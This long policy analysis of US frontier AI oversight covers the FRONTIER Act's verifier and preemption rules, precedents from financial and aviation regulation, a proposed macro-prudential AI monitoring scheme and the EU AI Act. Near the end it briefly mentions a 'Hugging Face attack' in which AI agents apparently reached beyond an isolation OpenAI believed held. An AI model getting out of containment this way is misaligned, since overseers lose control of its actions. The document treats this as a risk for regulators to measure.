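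Licensing would help with some of this. The Under Secretary of Commerce could keep out unskilled firms and would receive the IVO's reports directly, whereas an issuer could bury an unwelcome preliminary rating. But developers would still choose their own IVO. The main rating agencies had federal recognition from 1975 and had to register with the SEC from 2007, yet they still inflated mortgage ratings. Federal recognition may even have made matters worse, because many rules required banks and funds to hold highly rated securities, so buyers needed the grade whether or not they believed it. Similarly, a very large developer would need an IVO's verdict to comply with the law, even if nobody trusted that IVO.

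The Under Secretary would also have to notice when an IVO was too lenient with its clients. That takes experienced staff, and the FRONTIER Act provides no money to hire them. In the rotation study, the states that spent the least on training tended to have the most lenient examiners. An office that couldn't afford engineers would have trouble telling a lenient verdict from a reasonable one.

A better remedy is to take the choice away from the developer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors commonly reported readings just under the legal limit, whatever the actual level. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, the regulator assigned auditors to some of them at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund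 and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the regulator made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

AI would be harder to check, because a technician can repeat a smoke measurement but there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. Random assignment would still remove the reward for leniency. Companies that now choose who checks them might resist it. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. The final Dodd-Frank Act only required the SEC to study the idea, and issuers still choose their agencies.

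If Congress wanted IVOs assigned at random, there would be too few at first, since random assignment requires more than one. Once there were three or four, Commerce could rotate them among developers on a fixed schedule, as the Riegle Act did with bank examiners. Each IVO would know that a rival would soon inspect the same models and records. Commerce could then compare their verdicts on the same company and find out which IVO was too lenient, which no regulator could learn while each developer kept the IVO it liked.

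## Whether federal law should override the states

Rotating verifiers would give each developer more than one checker inside a federal system. The states provide more checkers outside it, and Congress has to decide how much state authority to preserve.

When Congress preempts state law, it can make the federal rule a floor, which lets states demand more but not less, or a ceiling, which bars them from adding to it. Suppose federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident. A state could require the report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling, even if 72 hours turned out to be too long.

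Congress can also take a middle position, forbidding states to write their own rules but still letting their attorneys general sue under the federal ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for the June draft of the Great American AI Act, calls this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers".

### From an executive order to a floor

President Trump first tried to override the states without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny some federal broadband money to states that had them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC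 to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

None of this cancels a state law. A president can ask a court to strike one down, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt one. The results so far, recounted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), are mostly pressure on states. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May Colorado replaced the Act with a milder law before any court had ruled. The FTC missed the order's 90-day deadline, then in July asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

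Other states kept legislating. Six months after the order, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that state lawmakers had moved from sweeping bills to narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots for children and catastrophic risk. Illinois enacted its frontier law a month later.

The June draft would have given preemption a proper legal basis. Section 121 would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, lawsuits under common law (law made by judges), and rules on what happens after a company deploys a model. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

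How many other state laws the draft would have displaced depends on how courts would have read the word "specifically". Bullock thinks they would have looked at what a state law does rather than what it says it regulates. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of certain meat, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law alone regulates. Similarly, a state might require a chatbot to be safe for children and call this a rule about deployment. If a company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might well call it a rule about development. Bullock expected the draft to displace laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a Texas ban on building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

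The sponsors dropped section 121 when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9 of that bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. The section does not affect laws that protect minors or rules for the companies and people who use models. Section 9 is much closer to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had said would be reasonable.

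But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out a timing problem with the exchange. States would lose their authority immediately, while the market in private verifiers could take years to develop. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework rules, but developers might not need a federal framework until January 2028. The bill's preemption also has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years.

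On November 19 Trahan proposed turning section 9 into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not been released, so the bill as introduced still sets a ceiling. The incoming Democratic majority may prefer the floor.

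### What a floor would leave standing

The difference matters most for companies and models that the federal bill does not cover. For example, a developer might have earned $600 million in revenue last year, spent $800 million on AI over the past three years, and trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The states would count it as a large developer because its revenue exceeds $500 million, so it would have to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, because the company has spent less than $1 billion on AI.

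| State rule | Under the July ceiling | Under the November floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for serious incidents | Displaced | Displaced, because the federal 72 hours is stricter |
| The duty of the developer in the example to publish a framework | Displaced, with no federal duty in its place | Probably survives |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably survives, since section 9 does not list it | Survives |
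| A future state law on models below 10^26 operations | Unclear | Probably survives |

The last row may become the most important because many of the most capable models already fall below the federal threshold, which officials could raise but not lower. If section 9 covers smaller models too, a ceiling would stop states from regulating the capable models that the threshold misses. If it doesn't, states could regulate smaller models freely but not larger ones, a result few people would intend.

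A floor has its own difficulty, because someone has to decide which of two laws is more protective. New York's law has the same 72-hour deadline as the federal one but defines a serious incident more narrowly, counting loss of control only if it hurts somebody. New York's law also applies to companies like the one in the example. A court that compared the laws as a whole might reach a different answer from one that compared them provision by provision. Congress could avoid much of the argument by specifying that courts compare them by provision.

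The case for a federal ceiling is that developers train one model for the whole country. The White House has called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions.

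CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures cover all of AI policy, from hiring software to deepfakes. Section 9 would displace parts of three laws that are already very similar, so it would achieve only a small fraction of any such saving.

### The 2004 exemption for national banks

Finance offers one fairly close test of what happens when a federal agency overrides state rules. Starting with North Carolina in 1999, states passed predatory lending laws that typically restricted high fees, penalties for early repayment, and loans that borrowers could not realistically repay. In January 2004 the OCC exempted national banks from these laws. It also claimed almost exclusive power to examine national banks and enforce the law against them, so the states lost their enforcement role too.

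Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so researchers could compare national banks with these competitors in the same state, before and after the exemption. They could also compare national banks in those states with national banks in states that had no such law, where the exemption changed nothing. If national banks' loans got worse only because of the housing boom, they should have got worse in both groups of states.

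Using these comparisons, Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White found that in states with strong laws, the default risk on national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans rose by 41 percent after the exemption. It rose by 21 percent on similar loans from lenders still bound by state law. Most loans were getting riskier at the time, so the 21 percent rise shows roughly what would have happened to the national banks' loans without the exemption.

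Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that after the exemption, national banks in states that had restricted prepayment penalties increased their lending with such penalties, relative to national banks elsewhere. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, lenders that still had to follow state law also made more of the complicated mortgages that postpone repayment of the debt. The exemption thus seems to have lowered standards even among lenders it didn't cover, because they had to compete with national banks.

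In a companion study, Di Maggio and Kermani measured the exemption's effect on local economies. In states with predatory-lending laws, they compared the tenth of counties where national banks were most present with the tenth where they were least present. The exemption increased annual lending by about 11 percent. House prices grew about 3.3 percent a year faster, and employment in businesses such as shops and restaurants expanded by 2.2 percent. Both then fell sharply. Mortgage delinquencies fell during the boom and rose in the bust, so anyone who judged the exemption in 2005 would have seen mostly benefits.

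The OCC replied to its critics that national banks made only a small minority of the riskiest mortgages. That is a good answer to the claim that the exemption caused the crisis, but the studies' claim is narrower and concerns loans in particular places. Their results may also reflect other differences between national banks and their competitors, since lenders were not assigned charters at random.

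The bigger doubt is how far the result carries over to AI. The OCC replaced fairly detailed state rules with a much looser federal standard, whereas the FRONTIER Act would replace thin state laws with federal duties that are stricter on paper. The 2004 evidence is therefore a warning about overriding state rules while providing little federal protection. That warning would apply to the FRONTIER Act if Commerce wrote weak minimum requirements or never hired the staff to enforce them. It would also apply during the year between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones.

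### The 2010 reform and *Cantero*

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reversed much of the exemption. Federal law now generally overrides a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. The OCC must judge each state law separately, and banks' subsidiaries lost their protection entirely.

The new test proved hard to apply. New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on money that homeowners leave with their lender to cover taxes and insurance. Bank of America paid no interest on some of these accounts, and customers sued. A federal appeals court sided with the bank, reasoning that a state could not control how a national bank used its powers, whether or not the interest was a serious burden. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning.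 It told the appeals court to decide the case by assessing how much New York's law interferes with banking in practice, using earlier cases as a guide.

Fourteen years after Congress wrote the test for when federal law overrides state banking laws, banks still didn't know whether they had to pay New Yorkers 2 percent interest on mortgage escrow accounts. In December 2025 the OCC reopened the dispute by proposing a formal finding that federal law overrides such state laws. The meaning of "more protective" could easily take as long to settle, and a developer may release several generations of models before a court decides a single case.

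### What several regulators cost

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) provides the best evidence that divided oversight is expensive. The study used software to sort 26 years of the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, into 100 topics, then measured how widely each topic was spread among federal agencies. A topic's score is one minus the sum of the squares of each agency's share of the text. If one agency writes 75 percent of the text on a topic and another writes 25 percent, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. Nuclear materials scored about that much, while purchasing from small businesses scored about 0.95.

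A company's score depends on how much of its annual report concerns each topic. If 60 percent of the report concerns a topic that scores 0.9 and the rest a topic that scores 0.4, the company scores 0.7. The study compared each company with others in its industry and with itself over time, and separated the effect of many agencies from that of many rules.

The detailed figures come from a working paper, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022). When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its overhead the next year rose by about $1 for every $100 of assets. Productivity fell by about 3 percent of a standard deviation and return on assets by about 5 percent. These effects are small. The effect on competition was more noticeable, with 8.6 percent more of a company's close competitors leaving its line of business. The published article found that small companies in particular were more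 likely to leave. They have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a compliance department.

The study attributes the costs more to inconsistent demands than to duplicate ones, because the costs were lower where agencies wrote documents together. In the working paper, however, the effect on overhead was only about a fifth smaller for companies that dealt mostly with topics on which agencies wrote jointly. If inconsistency were nearly the whole problem, joint work should have reduced the effect more, although the measure of joint work is rough.

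The study covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't measure what state laws cost. Its findings suggest that three nearly identical state laws should be much less of a burden than three contradictory ones. Harm to small companies, which the December order also stressed, is a weak objection to these particular laws because their expensive duties start at $500 million in revenue.

Divided oversight may also make regulators harder to influence. A 2026 summary of the research by Kalmenovitz and colleagues reports that companies with higher scores spent less on lobbying, probably because they couldn't tell which agency to lobby. None of this work counts the violations that a second agency caught, so it omits a possible benefit of divided oversight.

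### Whether two enforcers catch more than one

The case for several enforcers is that one can catch violations another misses. If two regulators each detect half of all violations and work independently, only a quarter of violations escape both (0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 75 percent.

But each regulator may work less hard because the other exists. If both success rates drop from 50 to 30 percent, together they miss 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) and catch 51 percent, so the country pays for two regulators and gets roughly what one would have provided. At 25 percent each, they catch only 44 percent, less than one regulator working properly. Two regulators therefore catch more than one unless each one's success rate falls below about 29 percent, a drop of more than two fifths.

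The political scientist Michael Ting analysed this problem in a 2003 theory of redundancy in government. In his model, effort is a burden to the agency that makes it, but all the agencies share in the result, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A second agency helps when neither agency fully shares the legislature's goals. If one agency already does, the second is unnecessary and may make things worse, because the committed agency makes less effort.

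Applied to AI, the model suggests that state enforcers are most valuable when the Commerce Department cares least about safety. Congress can't know who will run the department in five years, which is a good reason to keep state enforcement as insurance. The drawback is that a diligent federal office might do a little less if the states are also enforcing.

Agencies do seem to rely on one another. The CFPB, for example, openly plans to give low priority to firms that states can police. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) found a less obvious example. Listed American companies whose oversight was split among more agencies faced less scrutiny from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, yet paid higher effective tax rates. The study's explanation is that other agencies' oversight limits how aggressively a company can plan its taxes.

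If that is right, the IRS could relax without losing much, because the other agencies were doing some of its work. The findings are correlations, and they measure tax rates rather than violations caught. Still, they are more encouraging than the 44 percent case, in which all the agencies relax and none makes up the difference.

The arithmetic also holds only if the two regulators' mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same company report, and the report leaves out the problem half the time, both will miss it in the same half of cases, and adding more regulators who rely on that report would not help.

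### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting state and federal officials. They decided to play the video without explaining what it showed. According to lawyers whom Cruise later hired to investigate, a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

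California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. NHTSA opened an investigation that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine over a false report.

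Having several agencies helped only because two of them shared information. At first, they all relied on the same company's account. The state took the cars off the road, which it could do because it issued the permits. NHTSA would have needed a recall.

The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general access to many of the same reports that Commerce receives. That would protect the public if Commerce ignored a troubling report, but not if the developer left the troubling information out. A state that has opted in could also sue a developer for breaking the verification rules, but its case would stop if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A state could therefore act if the federal government did not sue, but perhaps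 not if it sued and settled for too little.

States would add more if they had their own sources of information. Whistleblower laws already provide one, and they would probably survive even the July ceiling. A state could also send inspectors into a developer's offices or demand the original records of an incident, as California did with the Cruise video. None of the three state frontier laws expressly gives officials the right to inspect a developer. The November floor would let a state add that right, while the July text might forbid it as a new auditing duty.

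## Whether merging or coordinating regulators closes the gaps

Adding enforcers leaves oversight divided and relies on one body to catch what another misses. After a crisis, reformers more often merge the agencies, so that no official can say a risk was somebody else's job, or keep them separate and create a council to watch for risks that fall between them. Britain merged its regulators before the 2008 crisis, and the United States created a council after it.

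### Britain's single regulator

The British government announced in 1997 that it would combine its financial regulators into one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA took over supervising banks from the Bank of England in 1998 and gained its full powers in December 2001. It oversaw both the soundness of financial firms and their treatment of customers. Because it was the only supervisor, a British bank could not switch to a more lenient one.

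Northern Rock, the lender whose depositors queued to withdraw their money in 2007, got less than a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers and borrowed most of the rest in financial markets. About eighteen months before it got into trouble, an FSA panel decided the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the time between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The markets stopped lending in August. In September the Bank of England had to lend Northern Rock money, and news of the loan started the run.

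The FSA's own auditors then examined how it had supervised Northern Rock and found four failings. The first, according to the FSA statement carried by Mondo Visione, was that supervisors had not engaged enough with the bank or pressed its managers on what would happen if market conditions changed. The other three were that senior FSA staff had not checked the team's work closely enough, the team was too small, and it had not made full use of what the FSA already knew about the bank's risks. None of these failings concerned jurisdiction, which the merger had settled by making the FSA responsible for Northern Rock.

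Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that its supervision of the bank fell below an acceptable standard but thought the effect on the outcome was "impossible to judge" (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The finance professor Jayanth Varma doubted that the published summary showed clear lapses, and noted that the auditors had described Northern Rock as an extreme case rather than normal practice. The claim that it was an extreme case became harder to believe in 2011, when the FSA also criticised its own supervision of the Royal Bank of Scotland, a much bigger bank.

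Britain still had a gap between the FSA and the Bank of England. In a 2009 review, the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, concluded that the FSA had concentrated on individual firms and the Bank on monetary policy, so neither had paid enough attention to dangers building up across the financial system. Paul Tucker, a senior Bank official, called this gap "underlap".

In April 2013 Britain split the Financial Services Authority in two. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, became responsible for the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority for the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. A third body, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, monitors the whole system and can order the other two to use certain tools, such as limits on risky mortgage lending. Britain therefore dealt with its gap by adding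 regulators and giving one of them some power over the others.

The new system has had at least one serious failure, again at a boundary between regulators. Many British pension schemes used funds that borrowed against government bonds and had to hand over collateral when bond prices fell. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, the Financial Conduct Authority oversaw the managers, and Irish and Luxembourg authorities oversaw many of the funds. The Financial Policy Committee had spotted the danger in 2018 but could not give orders to the Pensions Regulator. When bond prices plunged in September 2022, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall.

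### Silicon Valley Bank and the 737 MAX

Officials had no doubt about who should supervise Silicon Valley Bank. It had a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so the Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of both the bank and its parent, alongside the state. The bank had grown from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021 and had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when California closed the bank.

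The Federal Reserve published its own review seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, its head of supervision. Examiners had 31 supervisory findings open against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. But they had not recognised how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and they had not made it fix the ones they found. They had spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement and had still not delivered it when the bank failed.

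Supervision was divided even within the Federal Reserve. As the bank grew, it moved from the team for regional banks to the team for large ones, and the stricter standards for large banks took effect only gradually. In the review, Barr also blamed a policy change from before his time, which had lowered requirements and, by some staff accounts, made examiners feel they needed more evidence before acting. He had been in charge for eight months and had an obvious interest in blaming earlier policy, so this explanation deserves more caution than the count of open findings.

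The FAA had an even clearer responsibility for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that FAA staff received information about the change in fragments and never assessed the system as a whole. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf.

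After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and Europe and many other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on March 13, three days after the crash and later than most of its counterparts. Until then, those countries' separate power to ground the plane may have looked redundant, because they normally accepted the FAA's judgment on American aircraft.

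These two failures show that an agency with clear responsibility can still lack staff, misjudge a company or fail to pass information between its own departments. A single federal office for frontier AI could have the same weaknesses. The failures do not show that a clear lead regulator is a bad idea. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and the FAA deserves some of the credit.

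### The comparison across countries

Individual failures are poor evidence about structure, because every kind of regulator has some. In a 2011 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Donato Masciandaro, Rosaria Vega Pansini and Marc Quintyn compared how well the economies of about a hundred countries held up in the financial crisis. After allowing for other economic differences, countries with more unified financial supervision before 2008 did slightly worse, and so did countries whose supervisors scored higher on independence and accountability.

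The study gives reason to doubt any promise that merger alone will make a country much safer, but it does not show that merging regulators harms an economy. The countries that had merged their regulators were often rich, with large banks that did a lot of business abroad, and the crisis hit such countries hardest. The statistics can adjust for this only roughly. The study also measured economic resilience, which depends on trade, debt and government spending as well as on bank supervision. Its result on independence is another reason for caution, since few people think supervisors should be less independent.

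### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress considered merging regulators after 2008 but abolished only the Office of Thrift Supervision. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to coordinate the remaining regulators. The council has 15 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Ten can vote: the Treasury Secretary (the chair), the heads of eight federal regulators and an independent insurance expert. The other five, including three state regulators, can only advise.

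The council's strongest power concerns companies like AIG, which had grown enormous without a supervisor able to control the whole group. If the council decides that a nonbank financial company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, it can put the company under the Federal Reserve, with stricter rules on matters such as capital. Members in effect vote to fill a gap, one company at a time. The steps are:

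1. The council studies the company using public information and whatever other regulators hold, then asks the company for more if necessary.
2. It proposes a designation, and the company can argue against it at a hearing.
3. At least two thirds of the voting members must agree, and the Treasury Secretary must be one of them.
4. The company can challenge the decision in court. The council must reconsider it every year.

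The council has designated four companies this way.

| Company | Designated | Removed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, a lender | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86 percent |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, on evidence that is partly secret |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, although its assets had grown |
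| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

MetLife won because the council had broken its own rules. The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress and asked only how much damage would follow. Judge Rosemary Collyer called the process "fatally flawed", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). She also faulted the council for ignoring what the designation would cost MetLife, according to AP's *Judge*. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018.

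GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work, because it gave the company a strong reason to become smaller and safer, and the company did. But the Federal Reserve never finished the special rules it proposed for designated companies, so none of the four ever had to follow them. The first designation came three years after the law that allowed it, and there is no public record of the council starting the process for any company since 2014. The Congressional Research Service suggests that designating only four companies was politically unsustainable, since each could complain that its rivals had not been designated.

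The council's other powers are mostly powers to recommend. It has used its formal procedure for recommending tougher rules to an agency only once, in 2012, when it proposed changes to money market funds. The SEC then acted, so the procedure can succeed. No agency has used the council's process for settling disputes over jurisdiction. According to GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), the council had also made recommendations on interest-rate risk before that risk contributed to the bank failures of 2023. GAO again advised Congress to give the council powers that match its mission.

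In the British pension crisis, too, an official body identified a danger but could not make anyone deal with it. Coordination seems to help regulators see risks that cross boundaries, but it does much less to get anyone to act on them.

The council's present leaders want to use designation even less. In December 2025 the chairman of the SEC called the idea "misguided from the start" in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025). In July 2026 the financial agencies' inspectors general reported in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee had not met in the nearly five years they examined, though its charter required quarterly meetings. The council said that it had no company to consider and that other committees were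 watching for threats. The inspectors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter.

The council proposed new guidance in the Federal Register (2026) in March. Under the proposal, it would try to address risky activities across the industry before considering any one company for designation. It would designate a company only after estimating how likely the company was to get into serious trouble and finding that the expected benefits justified the costs. Before deciding, it would also tell the company what changes would make designation unnecessary. As of July the council was still working on the final version, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

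Some of this is sensible. A company that knows how to avoid designation may do what GE Capital did, without years of argument. The proposal would also let the council write to an agency about a risk and ask what it planned to do by a set date, which would at least leave a record of who knew. But the estimate of likelihood would have been a serious obstacle to designating AIG, whose collapse is the kind the council exists to prevent. If the council had relied on the Office of Thrift Supervision's view of AIG's swaps in 2007, it would have found little benefit in designating the company.

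### Hubs and triggers for AI

The AI proposal closest to the council is the "hub and spoke" model. A central office with technical experts would advise the sector agencies, which would keep their powers. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recorded this idea in a 2024 report on AI accountability, after Google and others supported it in a consultation. NTIA suggested that the federal government could keep registers of high-risk AI uses, harmful incidents and audits, and could evaluate or certify systems where needed.

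An incident register would help with the faulty update described earlier, which caused different errors in a triage tool, a bank and a car. If the FDA, a bank examiner and NHTSA all reported the errors to the hub, its staff could notice that the products used the same model and had received the same update in the same week.

The hub's next step would depend on its powers. If it could only advise, it would have to tell the three agencies and hope that the developer cooperated, and it would learn about a developer's internal incidents only if the developer chose to report them. A hub that could demand records and order a correction would amount to a federal regulator for frontier AI, and Congress would have to create it by statute.

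In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a way to solve the second problem, the failure to act on a warning. "Macro-prudential" regulators look for risks building up across an industry, even if each firm looks safe alone. The proposal covers models that developers use internally. Developers, outside testers and researchers would send reports to a government clearing house, which would pass each one to a group responsible for that kind of threat, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Each group would have agreed in advance on responses such as isolating a network or withdrawing access.

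The plan also sets safeguards by formula, much as bank rules require more capital for riskier loans. The first of three indicators estimates how much damage a model could do by multiplying its training compute by scores between 0 and 1 for autonomy and reach:

damage potential = compute × autonomy × reach

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach because few systems depend on it. Its damage potential is 10^25. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its damage potential rises to 5 × 10^25, and the developer would need stronger safeguards for the same model.

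The second indicator counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals might count in full, and an hour with only the public version as a fifth of an hour. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model that could do a lot of damage, has had little testing or behaves inconsistently would face tighter limits, such as fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits.

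Controls would tighten at once if a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance. A separate index would track how fast the potential for damage was rising across the biggest developers, along with their results on tests of dangerous abilities and agents' skills. If the index rose quickly, officials would have to explain publicly whether they were tightening requirements for everyone.

This responds well to the long delays at the Federal Reserve and the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it makes officials justify doing nothing. But it still lets them decide whether to act, and the precedent in finance is discouraging. Since 2016 the Federal Reserve has been able to make large banks hold extra capital when risks are building up, but it left the requirement at zero for at least nine years. The Bank of England, which has a similar power, raised its requirement to 2 percent.

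The first indicator also has a weakness, because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every developer doubled its agents' autonomy, every score would stay the same, and the formula would miss the kind of industry-wide change the plan needs it to detect. The tests of agents' skills might catch that change, but fixed scales would be a simpler solution.

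Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents involved, so an honest assessment would have given them a very low score for reach. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum reach score for powerful models, even those in a sealed test. That minimum is hard to set because it would largely determine the result for the models people worry about most.

Nobody has tested the plan, and most of its numbers are placeholders. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in which the export-control bureau would receive reports and CAISI would assess them, and acknowledges that neither has authority to require reports or enforce the system. Until Congress gave them that authority, a developer could leave whenever it found the formula inconvenient, as the investment banks could leave the SEC's programme before 2008.

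### One European law and many enforcers

The European Union has a single AI law for all 27 countries, as supporters of a horizontal statute want, but it still divides enforcement among regulators. Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on the products and services that companies build with those models.

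If the three companies that license the same model operated in the EU, the AI Office would oversee the model. A national authority for medical devices would handle the triage tool, and a national financial supervisor would normally handle the bank's lending system. The car would fall mostly outside the AI Act, under separate European rules on vehicles. The Act thus leaves many uses of AI to sector regulators, roughly as defenders of the American approach recommend, and adds a central office for the model.

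The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act gave the AI Office a larger share of supervision. Under the amended *Article 75*, it also has exclusive responsibility for certain AI systems, chiefly those built by the developer of the underlying model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) calls this a significant expansion of the Office's powers. A recital published by the Council of the EU attributes the amendments to a concern that supervision under sectoral and national laws might create "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

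Europe had already seen such problems with its 2018 privacy law. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator led most of the biggest cases, and regulators in other countries often complained that it was slow. Having one office in Brussels oversee general-purpose models prevents a developer from choosing its enforcer through the location of its headquarters.

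The amendments also postponed much of the law. The table shows which duties apply as of December 2026.

| Duties | Main enforcer | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models | AI Office | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Banned uses of AI | National authorities | Since February 2025, with two new bans since December 2, 2026 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | National authorities | Since August 2, 2026 |
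| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions | National authorities | From December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | National authorities | From August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027 |

The delays therefore affect the rules on uses, while the rules on models went ahead. National Law Review warns companies not to read the amendments as a general pause, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they withdrew nothing already in force. For frontier AI, the rules on models were probably the right part to keep, since sector regulators can already deal with many of the uses.

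European law also avoids a mistake in the FRONTIER Act by letting the Commission adjust which models are covered. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its maker, if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can change that figure, and can designate a model trained with fewer operations because of the model's capabilities. If capable models keep needing less computation to train, the Commission can respond without a new law.

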